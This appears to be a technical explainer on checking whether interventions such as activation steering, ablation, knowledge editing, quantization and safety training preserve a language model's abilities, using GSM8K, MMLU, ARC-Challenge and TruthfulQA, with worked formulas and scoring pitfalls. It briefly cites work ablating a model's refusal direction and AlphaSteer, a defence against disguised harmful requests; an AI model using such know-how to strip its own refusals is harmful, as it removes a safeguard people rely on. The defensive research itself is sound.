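# Benchmark Batteries (GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA) as Tests of Whether an Intervention Preserves a Language Model's Capabilities

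## What is a capability preservation check?

A capability preservation check compares a language model's test scores before and after an *intervention*, which is any deliberate change to the trained model's weights or to its activations (the numbers it computes while it runs). Researchers usually want an intervention to change one thing, such as the model's tone, a fact it has stored, or the memory it takes up, and to leave everything else as it was. They check this by running the same *battery*, a fixed set of standard tests, on both versions of the model. The battery often includes GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (hard school science questions), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a popular misconception).

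A recent case dates from October 2026. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, wanted a model to take on two attributes at once, a language and a behaviour: to answer in German, say, and to answer formally. They used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone. To see what this did to the rest of the model, they tested two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on MMLU, on the easy and challenge parts of ARC, and on Winogrande, where the model completes a sentence with one of two options. They compared adding each vector at a constant strength with their own method, in which a small trained gate works out from the model's current state how much of each vector to add. The average accuracies of Gurgurov and colleagues, in per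 cent, came out like this:

| Condition | 8B model | 3B model | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.6 | 67.0 | 70.7 |
| One attribute, constant strength | 62.9 | 61.7 | 62.3 |
| One attribute, gated | 72.1 | 64.2 | 68.1 |
| Two attributes, constant strength | 32.0 | 51.2 | 41.6 |
| Two attributes, gated | 65.6 | 62.2 | 63.9 |

Guessing earns about 25% on a four-option question and 50% on Winogrande, or about 31% on the average of these four tests, so a score of 41.6% doesn't show that a model kept more than half of what it knew. The 41.6% also describes neither model, because the 8B model scored at chance level, with 25.1% on MMLU and 50.1% on Winogrande, while the 3B model scored well above chance. The gated method stays within about seven points of the unsteered average. Gurgurov and colleagues expected some loss of this kind, since steering works by changing the model's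 internal representations.

Such a table helps a reader judge whether the intervention changed only what its designers meant to change. Measuring the intended effect can't show this. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, 2026) tested five pairings of a model with an editing method, making a thousand successive edits to the model's stored facts. Three of the five fell to chance level on MMLU. Yet every edit succeeded, and the usual test of whether neighbouring facts had stayed the same looked normal, so someone who checked only those two measures would have judged all five pairings successful.

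Safety researchers also use the check to rule out the possibility that one training method yields a less misaligned model than another only because it made the model worse at everything, including misbehaving. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) includes eight reasoning and knowledge benchmarks for this reason. On most of them, scores were within a narrow range across all interventions and baselines, so a general loss of capability is unlikely to explain the differences in behaviour.

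### The residual stream, directions and subspaces

Steering modifies what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Each layer reads from that vector and adds the result of its computation back in, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

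Layers pass information to each other through the stream, which does no computing itself. Its capacity is in high demand. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer removes it, and so does any vector an experimenter adds.

A *direction* is a vector of length one in this space, and researchers often use a direction to represent a concept. Sentiment is a well-studied example. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) recorded activations on positive adjectives such as "incredible" and negative ones such as "horrible". The simplest of their five methods for finding a sentiment direction subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one. In the small model GPT-2, all five methods gave similar directions, with cosine similarities from 0.73 to 0.99 (1 means identical), whereas a random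 direction had a similarity of 0.02 or less with each of them. The dot product of a token's vector with the sentiment direction measures how positive that vector is.

A single direction may not capture the whole concept, though. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) took 221 events, each told once happily and once unhappily in each of eight styles, and measured how the activations differed within each pair. On average, the differences aligned closely with one shared direction, but for an individual pair, that direction typically accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of the difference. Part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. Capturing more of sentiment requires a *subspace*, the set of all vectors that can be built by combining a few directions, such as the plane spanned by two directions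 that don't coincide.

### The two formulas

Steering adds a multiple α of a chosen vector v to the residual stream x:

x' = x + αv

Directional ablation removes whatever component x has along a unit vector r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

Both are easy to follow in two dimensions. Let the sentiment direction be r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let a token's vector be x = (5, 0). The token's sentiment reading is r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.

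Steering towards positive sentiment with v = r and α = 2 gives the new vector (5, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 1.6). Its sentiment reading is 3.72 + 1.28 = 5, an increase of α, whereas a negative α would have lowered the reading.

Ablating sentiment subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 0), which leaves (3.2, −2.4). The sentiment reading is now 1.92 − 1.92 = 0. Ablating a subspace repeats this subtraction for each of several mutually perpendicular directions that span it, using the reading along each direction.

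Neither operation changes the vector's component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), which stays at 4, so a later layer that reads only that component is unaffected. But an unrelated ability might depend on the first coordinate, which steering raises from 5 to 6.2 and ablation lowers to 3.2. Real models have far more dimensions in which to keep abilities separate, but nobody can assume that every ability is perpendicular to the direction of interest, so researchers test whether the intervention has damaged other abilities.

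The check goes back to early work on activation steering. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a steering vector by subtracting the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love". They also tested whether steered models could still complete factual sentences, using a set of nearly 30,000, and reported that the models kept their general knowledge.

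### Dose and baseline

The coefficient α alone is a poor measure of an intervention's strength. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) uses the *dose*, which is the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the unsteered residual-stream vectors at the same layer. If 5 is a typical length in the two-dimensional example, then steering with α = 2 is a dose of 0.4. The ablation removed a piece of length 3, which is a dose of 0.6. Ablation has no adjustable coefficient, so its dose depends on how much of the direction the original vector contained.

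The correction matters in practice. Gurgurov and colleagues steered with vectors of length one, and searched strengths from 0.25 to 1 for Llama models and from 4 to 16 for Gemma models. Residual-stream vectors have a median length of about 12 in their Llama models and 200 to 300 in Gemma, so the strongest settings are doses of roughly 9% and 5–8%, despite the sixteenfold difference in strength. These doses are for a single layer. The vector is added at every layer, and additions tend to persist, so the total dose can be much larger.

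The *baseline* is the same model's score without the intervention, on the same questions and with the same settings. A published score can't replace it, because accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt, the number of solved examples before the question, and the grading method. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Anand, 2026) therefore uses identical test questions before and after editing and across all conditions. Anand also ran the whole procedure without an edit. This run reproduced the baseline to machine precision, so the evaluation itself could not have caused the changes he measured.

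Even with a sound baseline, a check covers only the intervention that the researchers ran. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model up or down on five personality traits, one at a time. Depending on the trait, MMLU changed by between +0.45 and −2.21 points and ARC-Challenge by between +2 and −6, which are small changes compared with the collapse in the October 2026 study. One good result also doesn't show that a method preserves capabilities in general. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one steering method largely preserved the abilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model when the target was compassion, but lowered its MMLU score by 16 points when the target was honesty.

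### Other interventions that need the check

Steering and ablation leave the weights unchanged if researchers apply them only while the model runs. Other interventions change the weights. Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about a particular fact. Unlearning tries to remove a body of knowledge, such as the contents of a book. Pruning deletes weights or entire components to make the model smaller or faster. Quantization keeps the weights but stores each one with fewer bits. Safety training trains the model further on examples or rewards that favour the behaviour its developers want.

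Quantization is the simplest of these to test, because it isn't meant to change the model's answers at all. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) compared a 16-bit Llama model of 8 billion parameters with 13 compressed versions of it. The smallest version, at roughly 3 bits per weight, took up 77% less space. Its average score over five benchmarks was 65.5%, down from 69.5% for the 16-bit model, and its GSM8K score was 68.3%, down from 77.6%. Users can weigh these losses directly against the memory saved.

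### What a lower score can mean

With the other interventions, a lower score has several possible explanations. The model may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but no longer show it under the test conditions. The drop may also be the change the researchers intended.

A model can have an ability that a particular prompt fails to bring out. Turner and colleagues point out that asking a model to think step by step greatly raises its scores on many benchmarks, although the request adds no information about the task and doesn't change the weights. An intervention can have the opposite effect, preventing the model from answering correctly even though it still has the knowledge.

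A score far below chance can be a sign that a model has stopped giving valid answers. *ManiEdit* (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through repeated edits and found that two existing editing methods reduced its accuracy to near zero on three language tasks after 100 edits. One task was to label sentences as positive or negative. A model that could no longer recognize sentiment but still answered would be right about half the time by guessing. The near-zero score most likely means that the model had stopped producing either label, so it doesn't show how well the model could still tell positive sentences from negative ones.

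Gurgurov and colleagues scored their tests in a way that avoids part of this problem. They took whichever answer letter the model scored highest directly after the question, so a model that would have opened its reply with a German sentence lost no points for it. The guessing they found in the 8B model therefore isn't just a matter of format. It is reversible, because steering leaves the weights unchanged and switching it off restores the baseline. An ability "lost" to steering is one the model can't use while the vector is in place. After an edit to the weights, the baseline can be restored this way only if someone kept the original weights.

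An intended drop in accuracy can be as large as an unintended one. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews by sentiment. They counted this as a success because it showed that the model depended on that direction. If an edit to a fact about geography caused the same drop, it would be serious damage.

Whether TruthfulQA can serve as a preservation check depends on the intervention. When Raj steered models towards or away from hallucination, meaning confident invention, their TruthfulQA results moved in the intended direction in seven of eight conditions. TruthfulQA measures the target of that intervention, so it can't also serve as evidence that everything else stayed the same. It can do so when the intervention targets something unrelated, such as formality. Researchers have to decide which role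 each benchmark plays before they see the scores, because afterwards it is tempting to explain an unwelcome drop as an intended effect.

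## What do GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA each measure?

GSM8K measures whether a model can carry a short calculation through to the end, and MMLU how much it has retained from textbooks and exams. ARC-Challenge covers school science that simple word association gets wrong. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats things that many people wrongly believe. The four also differ in size, in what guessing earns, and in how a program turns the model's output into a score:

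| Benchmark | Test questions | Score from guessing | Usual scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 | 25% | Most probable answer letter |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | about 25% | Most probable whole answer |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | near 0% | Final number in a written solution |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | varies by question | Share of probability on true answers |

### The questions

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. A question in its style would be: "If a central bank makes banks hold more of their deposits in reserve, the money supply will most likely (A) grow, (B) shrink, (C) stay the same, (D) double." Many subjects need only recall, but others require the model to do a calculation or apply a legal rule to a case.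 The 57 subjects have different numbers of questions, so the overall score depends on how it is averaged. The official script counts every question equally. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) reports that averaging the subject scores instead changes the result by several points.

ARC-Challenge was introduced in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018). It contains 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong, drawn from 7,787 science questions written for pupils of about 8 to 13. Of the 2,590, 1,172 are set aside for testing. One program searched web text for a sentence that matched the question and an answer. The other chose the answer whose words most often appear near the question's words. An invented example is "Why does a metal spoon feel colder than a wooden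 one in the same room? (A) it is colder (B) metal carries heat away from the hand faster (C) wood gives off heat (D) wood is heavier." Word association favours A, but the right answer is B.

GSM8K consists of math word problems with no answer options to choose from. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) hired people to write problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The released test file has 1,319 problems, which the paper rounds to 1K. A typical problem might read, "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 50 rolls, and packs the rest in bags of 11. How many bags does she fill?" The solver has to find 72, then 22, then 2. These problems aren't hard for a bright 13-year-old, but a mistake in any step makes the final answer wrong.

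Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* themselves, on topics from health and law to conspiracy theories. A question in the same style would be "What happens to your eyes if you often read in dim light?" Each question comes with several true reference answers ("Nothing permanent happens") and several false ones ("You will ruin your eyesight").

### From the model's output to a score

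The usual way to score MMLU is to compare the probabilities of the answer letters. The prompt contains the question and all four options, and it ends with "Answer:". The model gives every token a probability of coming next, but the scoring program compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D. If these are 0.10, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.02, the program records B and ignores the remaining 0.55, which lies on tokens that aren't options. The model has to read the options, choose one and match it to its letter, but it doesn't have to write anything.

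ARC-Challenge usually gets a different treatment, in which the prompt contains the question but not the options. The program appends each option in turn and asks how probable the model finds that text. For an answer y made up of tokens y₁ to yₘ, following a prompt x, it computes

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

and picks the option with the highest total. Every extra token lowers the total, so short answers have an advantage. Suppose that the model gives each of the three words in "it is colder" a probability of 0.2, and each of the eight words in "metal carries heat away from the hand faster" a probability of 0.4. The totals are −4.8 and −7.3, and the wrong answer wins. Divided by the number of words, they become −1.6 and −0.9, and the right answer wins. Researchers therefore often divide by length, and a baseline scored one way isn't comparable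 with an altered model scored the other way.

This method uses the model's estimate of how plausibly a text follows a question. It suits weak models and models without chat training because it doesn't require them to work with lettered options. However, the prompt doesn't list the alternatives together, so the model can't rule any of them out.

The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA uses the same likelihoods, but it scores the share of probability given to the true answers rather than the model's top choice. The program adds up the probabilities of the true answers and divides by the total for all the answers. If two true answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and two false ones have 0.05 and 0.02, the score for that question is 0.03/0.10, or 30%. A model that assigned all four answers equal probability would get 50%, but with a third false answer it would get 40%, so the chance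 level varies by question. The score can also change by a few points even when the model's top-ranked answers stay the same.

On GSM8K, the model generates text until it reaches a stopping point, and a scoring program then searches the text for the final number and compares it with the correct one. The program doesn't check the working, so a model sometimes gets credit for a right answer that it reached by faulty reasoning. GSM8K still tests far more of the model's behaviour than a single prediction would, because the model must set out each step, reuse its own intermediate results, and finish with an answer that the program can find. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer without writing out the steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

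A small drop in accuracy per step can also cause a larger drop in accuracy on problems with long solutions. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never corrects itself, will solve about 85% of eight-step problems. At 95% per step, it will solve about 66%. The drop should be smaller for models that correct their mistakes.

A benchmark's name doesn't show which of these methods a study used. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes ARC-Challenge in three forms: with a direct answer, with written reasoning before the answer, and in Italian translation. Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA mainly as a test in which models write full-sentence answers and people judge them.

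### Why TruthfulQA is different

A wrong answer on MMLU or GSM8K usually means that the model didn't know something or made a mistake. A wrong answer on TruthfulQA can also mean that the model has learned human writing too well and is repeating a common falsehood. The questions target false answers that appear often in training text, so training a model to predict that text can make it more likely to give them. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on GPT-3, and threw out the ones it consistently got right. That left 437 questions, and they used what they had learned to write 380 more.

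The results support this. Larger models, which do better on most tests, did worse on TruthfulQA. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. To check whether the phrasing of the questions was confusing large models, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question, turning it into ordinary trivia with the same form. The larger models did better on those versions, so they fell behind only where there was a popular misconception to repeat.

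What a model asserts depends partly on its disposition, which a prompt can shift. In the TruthfulQA study, the largest GPT-3 model gave true answers 58% of the time when instructions encouraged truthfulness, the best result of any model tested. But the prompt hardly affected the share of answers that were both true and informative. The instructions most likely made the model more cautious without changing its knowledge. Caution raises the truthfulness score when models write their own answers, because "No comment" counts as truthful, and a model that always gave that answer would score 100%.

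An intervention can therefore change a TruthfulQA score in at least two ways. It can damage the model's knowledge of a topic such as eyesight, or make the model more likely to answer with what people commonly say about that topic. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

### How the four tests became a set

This battery grew out of a public ranking of models and was not designed to detect damage to a model's capabilities. Staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, wanted to compare published results but found it nearly impossible, because developers gave scores without code and often chose prompts that favored their own models. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes their solution, the 2023 Open LLM Leaderboard, which asked every model the same questions in the same order. The leaderboard had begun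 as an internal tool, according to Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, written by an early contributor.

The leaderboard ran its tests with the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI. A short configuration file for each benchmark specifies the questions, the prompt and the scoring rule. The harness's developers, Biderman and colleagues, deliberately leave the choice of benchmarks to the user, so the leaderboard made a particular selection standard. It started with ARC-Challenge, MMLU, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. In autumn 2023 it added GSM8K, Winogrande and a reading test called DROP, according to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on DROP. It later removed DROP, which had serious scoring faults.

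The leaderboard also fixed the number of solved examples in each prompt. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* lists 25 for ARC, 5 each for MMLU and GSM8K, and none for TruthfulQA, although the harness always puts six question-and-answer pairs before each TruthfulQA question.

The leaderboard was a ready-made check for anyone who altered an open model, with free software, fixed settings and published scores for thousands of models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used it on 13 chat models. They ran MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and TruthfulQA before and after their intervention, using the harness with the leaderboard's settings. They also ran the leaderboard's other two tests, Winogrande and a shortened HellaSwag. Most scores stayed close to the baseline, but TruthfulQA scores fell consistently.

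In June 2024 the leaderboard replaced all six tests, partly because models had become too good at them. It also began rescaling scores so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, which is useful for preservation checks too. If a model falls from 70% to 55% on both GSM8K and MMLU, it loses about a fifth of its GSM8K score but a third of its above-chance score on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

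Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models, but researchers who modify models still use its original tests. Gurgurov and colleagues used three of them in their steering study, and *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing the safety of fine-tuned models, includes MMLU as an indicator of general knowledge. Some researchers build their own checks instead. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) steered models to rely on a supplied document over their own memory, and looked for side effects on questions where the two didn't conflict. Such a check is more likely to catch damage to abilities closely related to what the intervention changes, but it doesn't test arithmetic.

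The battery was assembled to rank models, which is a drawback when it is used to check whether an intervention preserves a model's capabilities. A test can be good at separating one model from another but poor at detecting when a single model gets worse, or the reverse.

### Why both runs need the same format

Including solved examples in the prompt can raise a model's score without changing the model. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored about 37.7% on MMLU with no examples and 43.9% with up to five per question. That six-point gap is as large as the biggest ARC-Challenge drop Bhandari and colleagues found when steering personality traits. If the baseline had five examples and the steered model had none, steering could appear to damage the model even if it had no effect.

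The scoring method can matter even more. Biderman and colleagues tested five models on ARC-Challenge, first by comparing whole answers and then by showing the options and comparing letters. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Whole answers | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 |

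Two of the models score close to chance when they have to choose a letter, while the two strongest score more than 20 points higher with letters than with whole answers. On the easy part of ARC, GPT-NeoX scored 72.4% with whole answers and 26.5% with letters. Biderman and colleagues read its outputs and found that it was failing to follow the lettered format. An intervention that disrupted only the link between an answer and its letter could cause the same drop in a model that kept its scientific knowledge.

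MMLU caused this kind of confusion publicly in 2023, when users noticed that the leaderboard's scores for Meta's LLaMA models were far below the published ones. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the scoring code. The largest LLaMA model got 63.6% when the program compared letters, 63.7% when the model had to write the letter, and 48.8% when the program compared whole answers, each with its letter in front. Falcon-40B got 55.8%, 57.1% and 52.7%, so it ranked higher than LLaMA only under the third method. The harness's developers then changed its MMLU scoring to match the original. *When Benchmarks are Targets*, by Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, found that models' relative performance is sensitive even to changes as minor as the order of the answer options.

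Evaluating a chat model involves another setting, the chat template, which is the set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Chat models learn to converse with these markers in place, and without them they may treat a question as text to continue. The original leaderboard left templates out, as did Arditi and colleagues, who said they were interested in relative changes and not absolute scores. That is a fair defence, since both runs lacked the template. But few people use a chat model without the template, and a steering vector built from templated conversations may act differently on a bare exam question. A stable score without the template is therefore weaker evidence about how the model performs in normal use.

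Written answers bring a further risk, because a program has to find the answer in the text. A strict rule accepts a number only after an agreed phrase, while a flexible one might take the last number. If a model ends the bakery problem with "so she fills 2 bags of 11", the flexible rule returns 11 and marks a correct solution wrong. The leaderboard's GSM8K test had a worse fault, which was that it cut off each solution at the first colon. Some models scored 0 as a result, yet did well on the later, harder mathematics test.

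Identical settings don't fully solve this problem, because the intervention can change how the model writes. Suppose steering towards friendliness makes a model open with "Happy to help, here's how it works:". The colon rule would then reduce its GSM8K score to zero but leave the baseline's score unchanged. Further training can have a similar but milder effect. Hugging Face noticed that chat versions of models sometimes score considerably lower in mathematics than the originals, apparently because they have become too wordy.

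Biderman and colleagues recommend saving every output and reading a sample, and the harness can record each answer. Researchers can then apply a more lenient rule to the saved text, or rerun the questions without the early cut-off. If the score recovers, the model could still do the arithmetic, and the intervention changed only how it presented the result. That change may still be a problem for someone whose software expects a number in a particular place.

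## Why not track capability along a single direction inside the model?

A single direction can't represent a model's capability, because different questions depend on different directions, and some depend on the same direction in opposite ways. The idea is appealing because sentiment has a direction of sorts, and a similar one for general ability would let researchers check an intervention by measuring how far it moves the model along that direction. For a steering vector, this would take one dot product instead of thousands of questions, and researchers wouldn't have to worry about answer formats. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, which seems to suggest a single underlying quantity, but a pattern across models needn't correspond to a direction inside any one of them.

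### The capability gradient

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, a test suite for steering methods, build such a direction from multiple-choice questions. They start with the *margin*, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong answer. A positive margin means that the model gets the question right. For each question they compute the gradient of the margin with respect to the residual stream, a vector that gives the rate at which the margin changes as each coordinate of the stream changes. If g is the gradient and an intervention adds αv to the stream, then for small α the margin changes by about

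α(g·v)

The average of these gradients over n questions is the *capability gradient*:

d = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

The Feature Overlap Score of a steering vector v is the absolute cosine between the two:

FOS = |v·d| / (‖v‖ ‖d‖)

The overlap score runs from 0, when v is perpendicular to the capability gradient, to 1, when they lie on the same line. A high score suggests that steering may interfere with what the model needs to answer questions. Ding and colleagues use the score only to help interpret their results. They judge whether a steering method preserves capabilities by the steered model's accuracy on four benchmarks, including MMLU. Experiments are needed to tell whether overlap scores predict capability losses in practice, but this score has a flaw that simple arithmetic can demonstrate.

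### How the average cancels

Suppose that a test has two questions. The model gets both right, with a margin of 0.5 each. The gradients are g₁ = (1, 0.2) and g₂ = (−1, 0.2), so the capability gradient is (0, 0.2). If the margins respond linearly, three different pushes have these effects:

| Push | Overlap score | Margin, question 1 | Margin, question 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
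| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 100% |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100% |

The push along (1, 0) makes the model miss half the test questions, even though it gets the safest possible score. The other two pushes get the most alarming score but change no answers.

This happens because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average margin, and the push along (1, 0) leaves the average margin at 0.5. Accuracy depends only on whether each answer is right, so a wider margin on question 1 can't make up for getting question 2 wrong.

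The same cancellation can happen on real multiple-choice tests. A steering vector that only raises the score of answer A increases the margin on questions where A is correct and reduces it on questions where A is the best wrong answer. If a four-option test spreads its correct answers and its best wrong answers evenly among the four letters, each group makes up a quarter of the questions, and the two effects cancel. On the remaining half, the vector has no overlap with the gradient, because Ding and colleagues always use the wrong answer that the unsteered model favoured. The overlap score is therefore zero, yet at a high enough dose the model will answer A every time and score 25%.

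The cosine also hides how much the gradients cancel when averaged, because it divides by the length of d. In the two-question example, each gradient has a length of about 1.02, but their average has a length of only 0.2, a loss of about four-fifths. Researchers could report this shrinkage as a warning, or they could average the squares (g·v)² instead, since squares can't cancel. That average is 1 for the push along (1, 0) and 0.04 for the push along (0, 1), so it ranks the more dangerous push higher.

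### A gradient is a local measurement

Even without cancellation, a gradient is accurate only for small changes. Later layers don't respond linearly, so a margin that barely moves under a weak intervention may collapse under a strong one. The cosine also ignores the intervention's strength, α, so a vector gets the same overlap score at 1% strength as at 100%, even if only the stronger intervention damages the model. Directional ablation fits the formula even less well, because it changes each token's vector by a different amount, sometimes in opposite directions, so no single v describes it.

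The gradient is also specific to one layer and one token position. Ding and colleagues compute it at the layer where they add the vector, for the last token of the prompt. That suits a test in which the model answers immediately, but on GSM8K the model may write a hundred tokens or more, and steering that continues during generation affects all of them. Gurgurov and colleagues added their vectors at every layer, and a vector perpendicular to the capability gradient at one layer may not be perpendicular to the gradient at the next.

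The choice of questions matters just as much, because a gradient computed from history questions gives little information about arithmetic, and one computed from a mixture may miss parts of both. Researchers could compute a separate gradient for each ability, but they would then have to track several directions.

### Protecting several directions at once

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks each capability along a direction inside the model. The intervention is safety training, which often reduces a model's general ability. Because training changes the model's weights, the directions are gradients in weight space rather than activation space. For each ability to be protected, the method computes the gradient gᵢ of the model's loss (its prediction error) on a small reference dataset. A small training step Δθ changes that loss by about gᵢ·Δθ, so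 a step perpendicular to every gᵢ leaves all the reference losses unchanged, to a first approximation.

To get such a step, they find perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, uₖ that span the same subspace as the reference gradients. They then remove from the safety update s whatever lies in that subspace:

s' = s − u₁(u₁·s) − … − uₖ(uₖ·s)

This is *orthogonal gradient projection*. It uses the same formula as subspace ablation, but applies it to a training update instead of a residual-stream vector. Sun and colleagues prove that the projected direction reduces the safety loss fastest among all directions that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order.

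Keeping the gradients separate prevents the cancellation. In the two-question example, the two gradients span the whole plane, so the method would block every push, including the harmful one along (1, 0). This would make training impossible in two dimensions, but a model with seven billion weights has plenty of directions left after the method blocks two.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that went through two rounds of safety training, first on example replies and then on pairs of better and worse replies. The general benchmarks, in per cent, came out like this:

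| Benchmark | Before training | Ordinary training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| HHH (choosing the better reply) | 88.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading edits) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |

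The projection prevented nearly all of the damage to instruction following and about half of the damage to AdvGLUE, but the MMLU score fell twice as much with the projection as without it. The paper's summary figure, the average gain across these six benchmarks and four safety tests, rises from 34.0% to 42.7%. This figure averages percentage changes from each starting score, and SimpleQA starts at 3.3%, so its recovery of 2.5 points accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual scores.

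Using only the second kind of training, they also compared a single direction, averaged over helpfulness and truthfulness reference data, with a separate direction for each dataset. The model scored 63.4% on IFEval with separate directions and 61.0% with a single one, while its SimpleQA and MMLU scores differed by at most 0.3 points. These results modestly support using separate directions, but the choice of reference data made a clearer difference. Protecting helpfulness alone left SimpleQA at 1.9%, compared with 1.6% for unprotected training, while protecting truthfulness alone brought it to 3.2%.

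The same experiments show how quickly a gradient goes out of date. SimpleQA ended at about 3.4% when Sun and colleagues recomputed the subspace every five training steps, but at 1.5%, no better than with no protection, when they computed it only once. Recomputing takes time, so a round of training on example replies took 2 hours 56 minutes with the projection and 1 hour 49 minutes without it, although mixing in general data took longer, at just over four hours. GPM, an older projection method from continual learning research, did about as well as theirs on MMLU after that round (73.0% against 73.2%) but scored 1.1% on SimpleQA, against 3.6%.

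Cancellation can return if researchers treat the whole model as one long vector, because agreement between the new task and the old abilities in one layer can offset a conflict between them in another. *AEGIS* (2026), which concerns the fine-tuning of models that control robots, projects gradients layer by layer for this reason.

### Finding a subspace without averaging

Another option is to keep every gradient and find the directions that matter most among them. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (Hao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each, regardless of sign. For (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.2), it ranks (1, 0) first, the direction that cancels out in the average.

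They aim to improve a model rather than preserve one. They confine some of its activations to the subspace while it writes practice answers, then remove the restriction and train the model on those answers. The result depends heavily on which gradients they use. For a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, gradients from only the tokens that make an answer right or wrong raised the GSM8K score from 11.0% to 23.0%. Gradients from the whole text raised it only to 13.3%.

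It's less clear that the subspace contains the ability it's named after. When Hao and colleagues built it from multiple-choice questions, the GSM8K score rose to 26.7%, slightly higher than when they built it from math questions. The two kinds of question may draw on a shared ability, or the restriction may mostly make the model's writing more compact, which could make its answers easier to grade.

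### AlphaSteer and the null space

The methods so far ask which directions an ability is sensitive to. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, ask instead which directions harmless prompts use at all. They want a model to refuse harmful requests that have been disguised to get past its training. Adding a fixed refusal vector achieves this, but the model then refuses harmless requests too. AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with one that it computes from the current activation x:

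x' = x + λWPx

Here λ sets the strength, the matrix P deletes the part of x that lies in directions harmless prompts use, and the matrix W turns the rest into the refusal vector. For a harmless prompt almost nothing remains after P, so the model adds almost nothing.

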